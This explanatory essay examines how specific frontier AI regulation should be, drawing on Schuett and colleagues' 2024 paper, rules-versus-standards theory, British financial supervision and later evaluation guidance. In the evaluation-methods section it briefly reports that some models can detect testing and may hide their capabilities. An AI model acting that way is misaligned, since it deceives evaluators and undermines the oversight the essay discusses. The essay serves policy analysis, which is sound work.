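# From principles to rules: a staged approach to regulating frontier AI

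## Rules and principles in regulation before frontier AI

In July 2024 five researchers, four of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a way to regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that lawmakers begin mostly with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside reviewers closely monitor how companies carry them out. It also recommended that governments quickly build up their own expertise, and that the requirements should probably become more like specific rules over time.

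Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The systems that qualify change as the technology advances. In mid-2024 they were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, all long since overtaken. Only a handful of companies have a frontier system at any one time.

The proposal draws on a decades-old debate among lawyers and economists about how specific legal requirements should be. A financial regulator in London staked its reputation on one answer shortly before the 2008 crisis.

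### Speed limits

A rule prescribes or prohibits a specific behaviour: do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway. A principle states an aim and leaves people to work out how to meet it: drive at a reasonable speed. (Legal economists call a principle a "standard". The word also covers the voluntary technical specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, which are something else.)

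With the 70 mph limit, officials decide in advance what speed is safe. Drivers can then check their compliance with a speedometer and officials can check it with a camera, which leaves little to argue about. With "a reasonable speed", the driver decides what is reasonable given the road and the weather, and an official decides afterwards whether that judgment was good enough. The official has far more discretion, and the driver has to guess how the official will use it.

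For several years Montana regulated speed by a principle rather than a number, requiring drivers only to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and prudent". The state's supreme court then held that the phrase was so vague that it violated due process, and Montana repealed the standard in 1999.

Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle, and a requirement to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release as a possible rule. The second example shows why they treat the distinction as a spectrum. It specifies what a company must do and by when, but leaves the company to choose the tests, and a regulator could make it much more specific by naming the test protocol. Requirements can also move along the spectrum in either direction. US nuclear regulation, for example, moved from rules towards principles.

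Rules give certainty and cost little to enforce, but they can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A 70 mph speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 75 on a dry, empty road and permits a reckless one to do 69 in fog. Companies can also satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, either through lazy box-ticking or deliberately. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal as a stark example of deliberate evasion. Rules about a new technology also go out of date, sometimes before a legislature can change them.

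Principles stay useful for longer than rules and leave companies free to invent better safety measures. But they create uncertainty, are more expensive to enforce, and carry a real chance that officials will treat similar companies differently. They also make responsibility less clear, because the company helps decide what the law requires. A cautious company may do more than it needs to, and a reckless one will convince itself that it can do less.

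For frontier AI, the most important advantage of principles is that lawmakers can write them before anyone knows which behaviour would achieve the aim. By contrast, lawmakers need some idea of how fast is too fast before they can write a good speed limit.

Past a certain point, however, more precision brings less certainty, as Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). Black compared three ways to make stockbrokers act promptly for their customers. A regulator can require them to execute every order below 10,000 securities within one business day. It can tell them to treat customers fairly. Or it can write the one-day rule with a page of definitions and exceptions. The one-day rule is clear, but brokers can avoid it by bundling orders together, and some customers would do better if the broker took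 longer. The page of exceptions may fit the aim more closely, but every added condition creates new gaps and inconsistencies. In Black's view, a requirement is certain when the regulator, the companies and whoever settles disputes share an understanding of it, and fairly precise drafting is only one thing that helps them reach it.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) analyzed the choice between the two in terms of costs. He distinguished them by when the law is given its content, which happens before people act for a rule and afterward for a standard. He treated the law's level of detail as a separate question. Rules can be elaborate and standards can be simple, so the usual complaint that rules fit badly is often a complaint about crude rules.

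A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to find out the right answer in advance. But it takes less work to apply, because companies, inspectors and judges don't each have to work out what it means. Rules also make legal advice cheaper, and people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to comply.

So it comes down largely to how often the question arises. Let *F* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* the saving each time somebody applies it, and *n* the number of cases before it goes out of date. The rule pays when

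*F* < *n* × *s*.

Suppose a rule costs 20 units more to draft than a standard but saves 1 unit per case. The rule breaks even at 20 cases. If only 15 cases arise before the technology changes, the rule loses 5 units overall, and the regulator should have kept the standard. If 150 cases arise, the rule saves 130 units overall.

This simple version leaves out the cost of errors by assuming that the rule and the standard distinguish safe from dangerous conduct equally well. Suppose the rule is a poor fit and its mistakes cost 0.9 units more per case than the standard's. The net saving per case drops to 0.1 units, so even 150 cases save only 15 units, which is too little for the rule to come out ahead. If its mistakes cost more than 1 extra unit per case, the rule loses however many cases there are.

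It also leaves out precedent and unequal information. Early decisions under a standard set precedents that make later cases cheaper, so the standard can gradually become something like a rule without anyone drafting one. And a company usually knows its own compliance costs better than the regulator does, so under a standard it can argue that the safer course was too expensive.

By these criteria, frontier AI seems poorly suited to early rules. Few companies are involved, the technology moves fast, and nobody can be confident that a given rule would pick out the dangerous conduct. But the error term also includes mistakes made under principles. If a single company's misreading of a principle could lead to a catastrophe, that one case outweighs any saving on drafting, and lawmakers cannot use the formula to work out how likely it is. That likelihood depends heavily on whether someone can catch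 the misreading in time.

### Principles on paper and in practice

That somebody is usually a supervisor, an official who oversees a company continuously, can demand information from it and has some discretion to correct what it does. Much of Black's work is about the gap between what a rulebook contains and what supervisors do with it. In 2008 Black distinguished four forms of principles-based regulation:

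- **Formal:** the rulebook contains broad principles, and the more detailed provisions flow from them.
- **Substantive:** officials behave in a certain way, whatever the rulebook looks like. They talk through the purpose of a requirement with companies and negotiate before they punish. They care about outcomes, leave companies to work out the means, and inspect the company's internal controls.
- **Full:** the regime is both formal and substantive.
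- **Polycentric:** the regime is full, and outsiders such as trade associations and consultants help to settle what the principles mean.

Formal regulation can differ completely from substantive regulation. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the province's securities commission still changed how it supervised firms. After the energy company Enron collapsed, British accounting regulators escaped much of the political damage by calling their approach principles-based, although the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

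Two years later, Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, dropped "full" as a separate category and added "dyadic". The new scheme combines two distinctions. The first, kept from the earlier list, is whether regulation is based on principles on paper (formal) or in practice (substantive). The second is whether it involves a single regulator and the companies under it (dyadic) or a network of regulators and other bodies, some of which use principles to govern one another (polycentric). International codes on bankers' pay are an example of polycentric regulation.

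The older distinction is more useful for frontier AI. A legislature can quickly create formal regulation by principle by passing a law that AI systems must be safe. Whether the regulator then reads a company's test results and challenges them depends on its budget, its hiring and its willingness to confront companies.

Black also identified seven paradoxes in regulation by principle, three of which bear directly on supervision. The seven concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. In each, a supposed strength of principles can turn into its opposite. For instance, flexible principles can lead nervous companies to behave alike, because they buy the same compliance system from the same few consultants.

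Principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement undermines them. This is the enforcement paradox. A company always risks reading a principle differently from the regulator. If officials punish every misreading, companies will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into a rulebook. But companies learn to treat a principle as optional if officials hold back. Holding back is tempting because a company can dispute what "a safe system of work" means but not the required size of a fire door, and a regulator without political support may want to avoid the dispute.

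The internal management paradox is that principles leave difficult judgments to a company's compliance department, which gains influence if it is already strong but is overwhelmed if it is weak. Black cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete understanding or acceptance of the compliance role was a significant hurdle.

The last paradox, which Black thinks is the ultimate one, is about trust. Principles-based regulation can build trust between a regulator and a company, but it cannot start unless some trust already exists.

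Detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems. Regulators can also be lax in enforcing rules, and companies still weigh the odds of getting caught breaking them.

### The Financial Services Authority

The most famous trial of these ideas was at the Financial Services Authority, Britain's main financial regulator until 2013. It had eleven Principles for Business, which covered matters such as integrity, due care and the fair treatment of customers, alongside several thousand pages of more detailed provisions. A predecessor body issued the first ten principles in 1992, and Black argues that it did so mainly to win a power struggle with the industry's self-regulatory organisations.

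In 1999 the Authority's chairman told investment banks that it would seldom punish a firm for breaching a principle alone. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) records that the leadership withdrew that assurance in 2006. The share of enforcement actions based solely on principles then rose from 30% in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08.

A 2005 case against the bank Citigroup shows how this power was useful. Five traders in its London office built a program to send sell orders for European government bonds to many markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed, and several were in disarray for days. No rule forbade this, because nobody writing the rules had imagined it. The Authority relied on two principles, one about due care and one about proper organisation and risk management, to fine the bank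 £4 million and make it hand over £9.96 million in profits. Black points out that the Authority could not have acted if it had only had specific rules.

By 2007 the Authority described itself as a "more principles-based" regulator. It gave four reasons: detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products, principles would last longer in a changing market, senior managers could understand them, and firms would attend to the spirit of the law. There was also a commercial reason, since London was competing with New York for financial business and politicians advertised British regulation as "light touch". Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, suggested that America should move towards the British model.

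Some of this regulation was demanding. Under a programme called Treating Customers Fairly, the Authority used a single principle to examine how firms designed, marketed and sold products to ordinary customers, and what happened to those customers afterwards. Firms had to collect evidence that they met six stated outcomes and send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff.

The Authority supervised large banks more gently. When the mortgage lender Northern Rock got into trouble in 2007, the Authority's supervision of it was found to have broken down. Officials should have been monitoring the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but Black writes that the monitoring was remote and ad hoc, and that the Authority as a whole believed it was doing far more. Adair Turner, who became chairman during the crisis, later told a parliamentary committee that the Authority had relied too much on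 markets to correct themselves and on managers to make sensible decisions, and that all the political pressure had been for lighter regulation.

The Authority then dropped the slogan and called itself "outcomes-focused", though it kept its eleven principles. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, remarked that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The real change was in supervision. The Authority increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to question big banks' business models instead of mostly checking that they had the right procedures. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25. Fines also rose.

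In Black's view, the trouble was arguably that the Authority was "not principles based *enough*". It had shown, in Treating Customers Fairly, that it could supervise intensively on the basis of one principle, but it never applied that approach to the soundness of banks. It faced different pressures in the two areas, since customers who had bought bad pensions were also voters, while the big banks could move their wholesale business abroad. Detailed rules did not fare much better in the crisis, and Black concluded that every regulatory technique in use failed at least once.

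This reading is sympathetic and also convenient, because if lax supervision never counts as a failure of principles, it is hard to see what would. Black allows for part of this, accepting that principles depend on trust, that the crisis had destroyed that trust, and that the blow to the substantive form of principles-based regulation was potentially fatal. Principles also make lax supervision easier to hide, since there is no broken rule to point to. But the more rule-bound securities regulation in the United States came through the crisis no better, which counts against the simple story.

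Cristie Ford, a Canadian scholar of securities regulation, looked at the same events and still preferred principles, on three conditions. First, a regulator needs enough staff, its own access to reliable information, the expertise to check what companies tell it, and a willingness to disbelieve them. The American programme for supervising the largest investment banks lacked this capacity. Seven people oversaw five firms, which used their own risk models to set their capital reserves. The staff completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the firms, Bear Stearns, collapsed.

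Ford's second condition is that regulators be able to deal with complexity. They should not assume that every innovation is useful, and where they cannot follow what companies are doing, they may need a blunt numerical limit as a stopgap. Canada capped its banks' assets relative to their capital, and Canadian banks got through the crisis comparatively well. Ford concludes that a rigid limit worked better than a poorly supervised flexible system, but might not work better than a well-supervised one. The third condition is that regulators be more diverse and more independent of the industry, so that they do not absorb its conflicts of interest and groupthink.

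Ford asks for scepticism where Black stresses trust, but the two are more compatible than they seem. A supervisor can reasonably take some of a company's account of itself on trust, but only if they are able to check it.

British financial regulation has since returned to broad duties, at least for ordinary customers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which took over the old regulator's conduct work in 2013, brought its Consumer Duty into force in July 2023. The Duty's central principle is that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under that principle, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also follow more detailed rules on products, price, communication and customer support. Most of this was familiar from Treating Customers Fairly.

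## How the paper decides how specific each safety requirement should be

Most regulatory regimes mix broad principles with detailed rules. The Consumer Duty, for example, puts detailed rules under one broad principle. Schuett and colleagues therefore think that asking how specific a whole regime for frontier AI should be is too simple. They ask how specific each requirement should be, and then who should write the details.

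A requirement to test AI systems before release, for example, can be more or less specific. The least specific version would require companies to use adequate methods for checking the properties of their systems. A more specific one would mention evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), list the capabilities to test for, and require independent testers to take part. The most specific would prescribe the whole procedure.

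### Three levels of law

Lawmakers can add detail at three levels. Legislation means the statutes a legislature passes. The EU's AI Act is legislation in this sense, although its official title includes the word "Regulation". Regulation means the rules that an agency or another part of the executive issues. Voluntary standards rank below both and come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

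Lower levels are normally more specific because they fill in the details of the level above. A statute might require companies to keep risks acceptable, a regulation might require them to send test results to an agency, and a voluntary standard might describe how to run the tests. Voluntary standards can still have legal effect. In the EU, if a company follows a standard from an officially appointed body, the law presumes that it has met the corresponding legal requirement.

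It can be hard to tell from a statute alone which approach a country has taken, because the statute is somewhat abstract even under a rule-based approach. The regulations and standards beneath it are then fairly specific. Under a principle-based approach, the regulations are abstract too, and even the standards may add only a little detail.

### How specific a requirement should be at most

Schuett and colleagues propose four questions for determining how specific a requirement can be. Lawmakers who exceed that limit risk writing rules that miss their objective or burden companies unnecessarily.

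*How well do people understand the risk?* Officials understand a risk well if they can trace the chain of events that leads to harm and predict how the risk will change, and if experts agree about it. Otherwise, a specific rule may target the wrong step in that chain, or a danger that turns out to be smaller than expected.

*Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk?* Officials might know how a thief would steal a model and still not know which defence would stop it. A good rule is easier to write if best practices exist, and harder if the right behaviour is complex, varies between companies, changes quickly or has side effects.

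*How important is legal certainty?* Companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires, which usually favours specific rules. But checking compliance with a long list of technical requirements can be very expensive, and some principles are easy to follow.

*How well do companies' incentives match the regulatory objective?* If a company already wants what the regulator wants, it will probably interpret a principle sensibly. If it profits from harming others, the regulator should either set specific rules for it or watch it closely. The regulator can judge companies' incentives partly by whether they follow voluntary standards, do the bare minimum or look for loopholes.

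Treating all four questions as limits is a problem because only those about risk and behaviour concern whether anyone could write a good rule. Legal certainty and bad incentives make a rule more desirable, but they don't make it any easier to write.

### Who should write the details

Another four questions divide the work between legislators, regulators and standard-setting bodies.

The most obvious factor is how much expertise and information each party has compared with the others, allowing for what they could learn. American nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, whereas in AI the companies know the most.

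Lawmakers also need to consider how often a requirement will need updating and how hard it will be to update. Legislatures are usually slowest. Standard-setting bodies can be slow too, especially when many participants have to reach consensus. Whether regulators are faster depends on the country.

The body that writes the details should have incentives that match the regulatory objective. A regulator that cares only about avoiding accidents may ignore the harm to innovation, which is a reason to leave more of the details to standard-setters. But if a standard-setting body is full of industry representatives, it may care mostly about keeping compliance cheap, and the regulator should then write more of the details.

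The last consideration is whether the higher body can oversee the lower one or take the job back. A regulator can keep some control over an industry-dominated standard-setting body by reserving the power to decide whether following that body's standard counts as compliance.

### Safety frameworks

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine practices from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), treating the practices as legal requirements to illustrate the method. The government published the document days before the first AI Safety Summit, calling it a potential menu for a very small number of companies and warning that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

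One of the nine is to have a safety framework, which the paper calls a responsible capability scaling policy. A company typically uses it to describe the model capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, commit to testing for them, set out those safeguards, and promise to pause development and deployment if it cannot put the safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies by mid-2024.

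Schuett and colleagues think a legal duty to have a safety framework should stay rather abstract for now, because neither the risk nor the right behaviour was clear enough for a specific rule. Many of the risks were new and changing fast, and attempts to set capability thresholds had barely begun in 2024. There were no best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards were adequate for which capabilities.

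Nobody outside the companies was well placed to write the details either, because the companies had most of the expertise and confidential information about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked. The requirement might also need updating faster than legislators, regulators or standard-setters usually manage. Schuett and colleagues conclude that companies should write their own frameworks, and that regulators should initially focus on overseeing them.

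That still leaves a fair amount for a statute to contain. In their view, legislation could be at least as specific as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, accepted that May. The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier systems throughout the life cycle, including before deployment;
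- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give examples;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a system at all if they cannot;
- assign people and resources to the job;
- publish how they are keeping the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information;
- explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the process.

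A law based on this model would specify which topics a safety framework must cover and let the company choose every number in it. It would also legally bind the company to its promise to stop. But a company that set its threshold high enough would never have to stop, so the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the regulator could challenge the threshold.

Companies have since agreed more about what a safety framework should contain than about how to set its thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they shared components such as capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry publication, capability thresholds are easier to measure than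 numerical estimates of risk but can miss how people would use a system. The brief describes other approaches as still emerging. Evidence that AI risk management works in the real world remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These findings support a law about as specific as the Seoul commitments, but not yet one that sets the thresholds itself.

### Model reporting

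Schuett and colleagues think that reporting requirements, by contrast, can already be quite specific. A law might require companies to disclose information about their models, their safety measures, and any safety or security incidents, either to the public or only to the government. The kinds of information a government would want are relatively clear, and many companies already publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model. Companies also have a reason to withhold information, because disclosure may reveal intellectual property.

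Regulators can write these requirements themselves. They collect information from companies all the time, and industry is less likely to sway them than to sway a standard-setting body. They would still benefit from asking companies and civil society groups what to request. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues expected American officials to write quite specific reporting requirements under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

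Schuett and colleagues argue for specific reporting rules partly because of companies' incentives, but those incentives are just as bad for safety frameworks. A company that would rather not publish its test results would also rather not choose a threshold it might cross. Yet Schuett and colleagues don't mention incentives when they discuss safety frameworks. The two cases differ because officials know what to ask for in a report but not where to set a capability threshold. In effect, Schuett and colleagues give officials' lack of knowledge more weight than mistrust of companies, which is a defensible ranking but one they never state.

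### Nine verdicts from 2024

The verdicts below date from 2024 and rest on sources no later than that July.

| Practice | How specific? | Main reason | Who adds the detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Rather abstract | Risks and adequate safeguards are unclear | Companies, under close oversight |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Rather abstract | The science is young and has no best practices | Companies |
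| Model reporting | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for | Regulators |
| Security | Middle | Existing security expertise helps, but AI-specific attacks are uncertain | Regulators and standard-setters, with national security experts |
| Vulnerability reporting | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Software companies already have good models to copy | Regulators for software flaws; more for standard-setters and companies on AI flaws |
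| Content identifiers | Rather specific | Standards from other fields can be adapted | Standard-setters, with companies' expertise |
| Risk research | Relatively abstract | Experts disagree about priorities and methods | Government institutes outline areas; researchers choose methods |
| Misuse prevention | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing | Companies; standard-setters may set objectives |
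| Data audits | Quite abstract | The risks in training data are unclear | Companies; standard-setters may recommend practices |

Five of the nine requirements are towards the abstract end. The choice of list favours more specific requirements, since the British practices were already fairly specific. Schuett and colleagues tried to correct for this by describing the practices as abstractly as possible. They accept that starting from a list still rules out the most extreme principle-based regime, in which the law would name no practices.

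Schuett and colleagues also call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and admit substantial uncertainty about many placements. A bigger problem is that they give no weights for conflicting answers. With security, for example, nobody was sure which AI-specific attacks were feasible or which defences worked, which was a reason for a principle. But experts had recently managed to write fairly prescriptive guidelines, and national security agencies knew a lot about stopping foreign spies, which were reasons for a rule. They put security in the middle. Someone more worried about the uncertainty could accept all of their answers and still put it next to safety frameworks. Legal certainty does not decide any of the nine cases.

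Requirements that are precise about results but leave the methods open are also hard to place on a single spectrum. Schuett and colleagues want the rules on misuse to be quite abstract, yet they suggest that standard-setters could require a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). A company could choose how to reach that level, as it could under a principle, but if the standard specified a test and a pass mark, the requirement would be about as precise as a speed limit.

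The method works best for vulnerability reporting, because there the paper separates ordinary software bugs from flaws in the AI model itself. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report bugs, and they know to protect honest researchers from reprisals, publish the rewards, and let researchers disclose a flaw after a set number of days. A regulator could write these practices into a rule. But it is often unclear how to fix a flaw in the model itself, so publishing it could mostly help attackers.

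### Evaluation methods since 2024

The same kind of split now makes sense for evaluations. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described the field as more art than science and thought even NIST's guidance should stay abstract. Their main worry was elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities through better prompts, tools or extra training. The best techniques vary by model, and a company's own staff are most likely to know them.

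Governments have since agreed on some methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent testers. Under the guidance, testers should define what they are measuring before they start. They should check whether a model could have seen the questions in training, and whether the test is so easy that the best models all score alike. If software grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgments. They should also record every change they make to the test. A regulator could already turn most of this guidance into rules.

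The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, tests of how a model tends to behave, most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, and how to interpret results. A safety framework needs much of what the guidance omits, because a high score on a biology quiz does not show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

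The network's guidance on elicitation partly supports the 2024 worry. It allows testers to use different prompts for different models when measuring what each can do at its best, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. A rule requiring the same prompt for every model would therefore lead testers to underestimate some of them.

NIST is cautious too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". That August it released another draft to help organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

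Two problems would weaken any rule that named particular tests. Benchmarks stop being useful faster than researchers can replace them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which recommends permanent institutions that keep refreshing the tests. In Kaplow's terms, a rule that named particular tests would apply to too few cases before it went out of date. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may hide what they can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, makes evaluations that still work in that situation a research priority. There is no consensus on how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models change, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

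So the 2024 conclusion needs only a partial update. Lawmakers can now be fairly specific about how testers document and check their work, at least for automated tests, but they still can't name a set of tests that would show a model is safe.

### Labels for AI-generated content

The verdict on content identifiers is the least convincing of the nine. These identifiers include watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself, and metadata, which is information attached to a file about where it came from. Schuett and colleagues think the requirements should plausibly be rather specific, because AI companies can adapt standards from other fields, such as those developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

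But they also report that the techniques are somewhat unreliable and that people can tamper with watermarks. They want new standards, such as ones for identifying the output of AI agents, to be somewhat abstract. They consider standard-setters well placed to do the work, but end by recommending "a more oversight-heavy, principle-based approach" to draw on the companies' expertise. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a verdict of "rather specific". The British list they started from also described the field as highly nascent, which by their own method is a reason for less detail.

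More recent evidence favours specific rules for part of the problem. Casper and colleagues write that the main barrier to watermarking and metadata standards is now standardisation and adoption. If companies already have workable tools and aren't using them, a rule requiring a common format could help a good deal. But Casper and colleagues are writing about child safety, where they consider the science comparatively mature, and even there they want safeguards that people cannot easily remove. A regulator could reasonably require companies to attach metadata in a named format, but for a watermark that survives deliberate tampering, it would do better to state the aim and let companies choose the method.

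## The staged proposal, its assumptions and the objections to it

Under most of these verdicts, companies would largely work out for themselves how to be safe. Schuett and colleagues therefore pair the principles with close oversight and recommend that governments start with three steps.

*From principles to rules* recommends that the law mandate principles, requiring frontier developers to keep risks at an acceptable level or to make their systems safe and secure. A good safety framework would be one way to comply. Some requirements, such as the categories of information to report, can be rules from the start, but most should stay fairly abstract, even in voluntary standards.

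Regulators should oversee companies closely. They need information, which probably means both reporting requirements and powers to investigate. Before deploying a new frontier system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, an idea that has since appeared in bills in Congress. Regulators also need enough discretion to correct bad practices. Independent outsiders should test models for dangerous capabilities and check companies' claims, for example that they followed their own safety policies.

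*Regulators urgently need more capacity.* They need people who can tell whether a safety case is convincing, and eventually they should be able to do this without outside help.

The regime would apply only to companies at the frontier. It should probably become more rule-based over time, "as best practices emerge and regulators build up capacity".

### The case for supervision

The oversight step is a form of supervision. Supervisors can read a company's internal documents, observe its meetings and interview its staff, as Peter Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Their responses range from informal advice to delaying a launch.

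Wills proposes that legislators prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay releases, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke licences.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind that essay, says supervision should be used only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision can achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills argues that frontier AI meets these conditions.

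Supervision doesn't necessarily require officials to work in developers' offices. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett points out that American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants, where the processes are physical, while British financial regulators tend not to station staff in banks. Bennett cares more about how often information reaches the regulator. He thinks the most serious future risks will probably come from models that companies use internally for AI research, and a regulator that only read a safety case before each launch could miss those risks.

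### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their recommendations:

| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Favours adaptable requirements and discretion for regulators |
| Many safety practices are still new | Makes it hard to name the right behaviour in a rule |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Favours letting them choose their methods |
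| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Makes close oversight necessary |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Shifts the work of finding safeguards to developers |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Makes it feasible to enforce principles |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Makes a major cost of principles bearable |

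If any of these assumptions is wrong, a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable, according to the paper. Lawmakers could specify permitted training procedures, list prohibited model capabilities, or cap the computing power used in training.

But not every failed assumption would favour rules. If developers' incentives were fine, they would need less oversight. And if officials could not judge a safety case, they could hardly write good detailed rules either. They might be left with blunt measures such as the cap on computing power.

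Some of the assumptions are fairly safe. Developers have unusual advantages in safety research because academics cannot afford to reproduce the largest models. Companies worth billions can also tolerate some legal uncertainty, but smaller firms could not if the regime spread to them. The assumptions about incentives, expertise and judging are easier to dispute.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The replacement, Anthropic's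 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review, and has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. All three leading developers have walked back or worked around safety commitments in the past two years, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

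This is good evidence that competition can override a company's stated intentions. It also points to a weakness in any law that leaves safety frameworks to the companies, because Anthropic could still have deleted the promise if a statute had merely required it to have a framework. A statute modelled on the Seoul commitments would have been harder to escape, because the duty to stop would have been in the law.

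Companies with bad incentives may need rules rather than principles. ARI similarly argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Schuett and colleagues also raise the problem of bad incentives, but they say it is unclear whether it favors rules or principles, because a company that would misread a principle to suit itself would also look for loopholes in a rule.

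Their best reply is that a supervisor can ask for things the company did not prepare. Bennett considers this power the strongest possible countermeasure to gaming, since predictable reports are the easiest to game. But it works only if the supervisor uses it. Distrust is a better argument for rules that a company can follow only by doing the thing that matters, such as reporting a serious incident by a deadline, than for rules that name a particular safety test, which a company could pass without making its model much safer.

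Anthropic's explanation also suggests that part of the problem is the lack of a common obligation. A duty that bound every competitor, whether a principle or a rule, would leave a company at less of a disadvantage for keeping its promises.

### Judging what you could not write

Regulators who know too little to write rules may also know too little to check companies. This objection follows from the proposal's assumptions that regulators lack expertise but can judge safety cases. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging safety cases is significantly easier than specifying rules, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help.

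This argument has some merit. A rule has to fit every company and many future models, while a reviewer assesses one safety case, can send back questions, and needs to find only one serious flaw to reject the case.

Approving a safety case is harder, because the reviewer has to notice what the company left out. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) writes that there is no established science for robustly evaluating an AI system's risks or for reliably reducing them. This makes it harder to review safety cases as well as to write rules. Bennett notes that frontier AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that exist for banks and nuclear plants. He takes this as a reason for flexible supervision, but it also makes supervision harder to do well.

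When nobody is sure whether a system is safe, the outcome therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that doesn't know enough will delay deployment if the company must first convince it that the system is safe, but will have to allow deployment if it must itself prove that the system is unsafe. Schuett and colleagues suggest safety cases but take no position on which enforcement measures are best, so they don't settle who should have that burden.

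Financial supervisors make the job easier by first checking whether a bank has a sound process for managing risk, and only occasionally examining the underlying data. An AI supervisor could do the same, and try to replicate a test result when something looked wrong. But a company can follow an orderly process and still reach the wrong answer, and before 2008 the Financial Services Authority relied too much on checking procedures.

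The shortage of expertise may be less severe than it looked in 2024. Dean Ball opposes a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired able experts. Supervision would not need an enormous staff either. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so the same ratio would require 45 to 120 supervisors.

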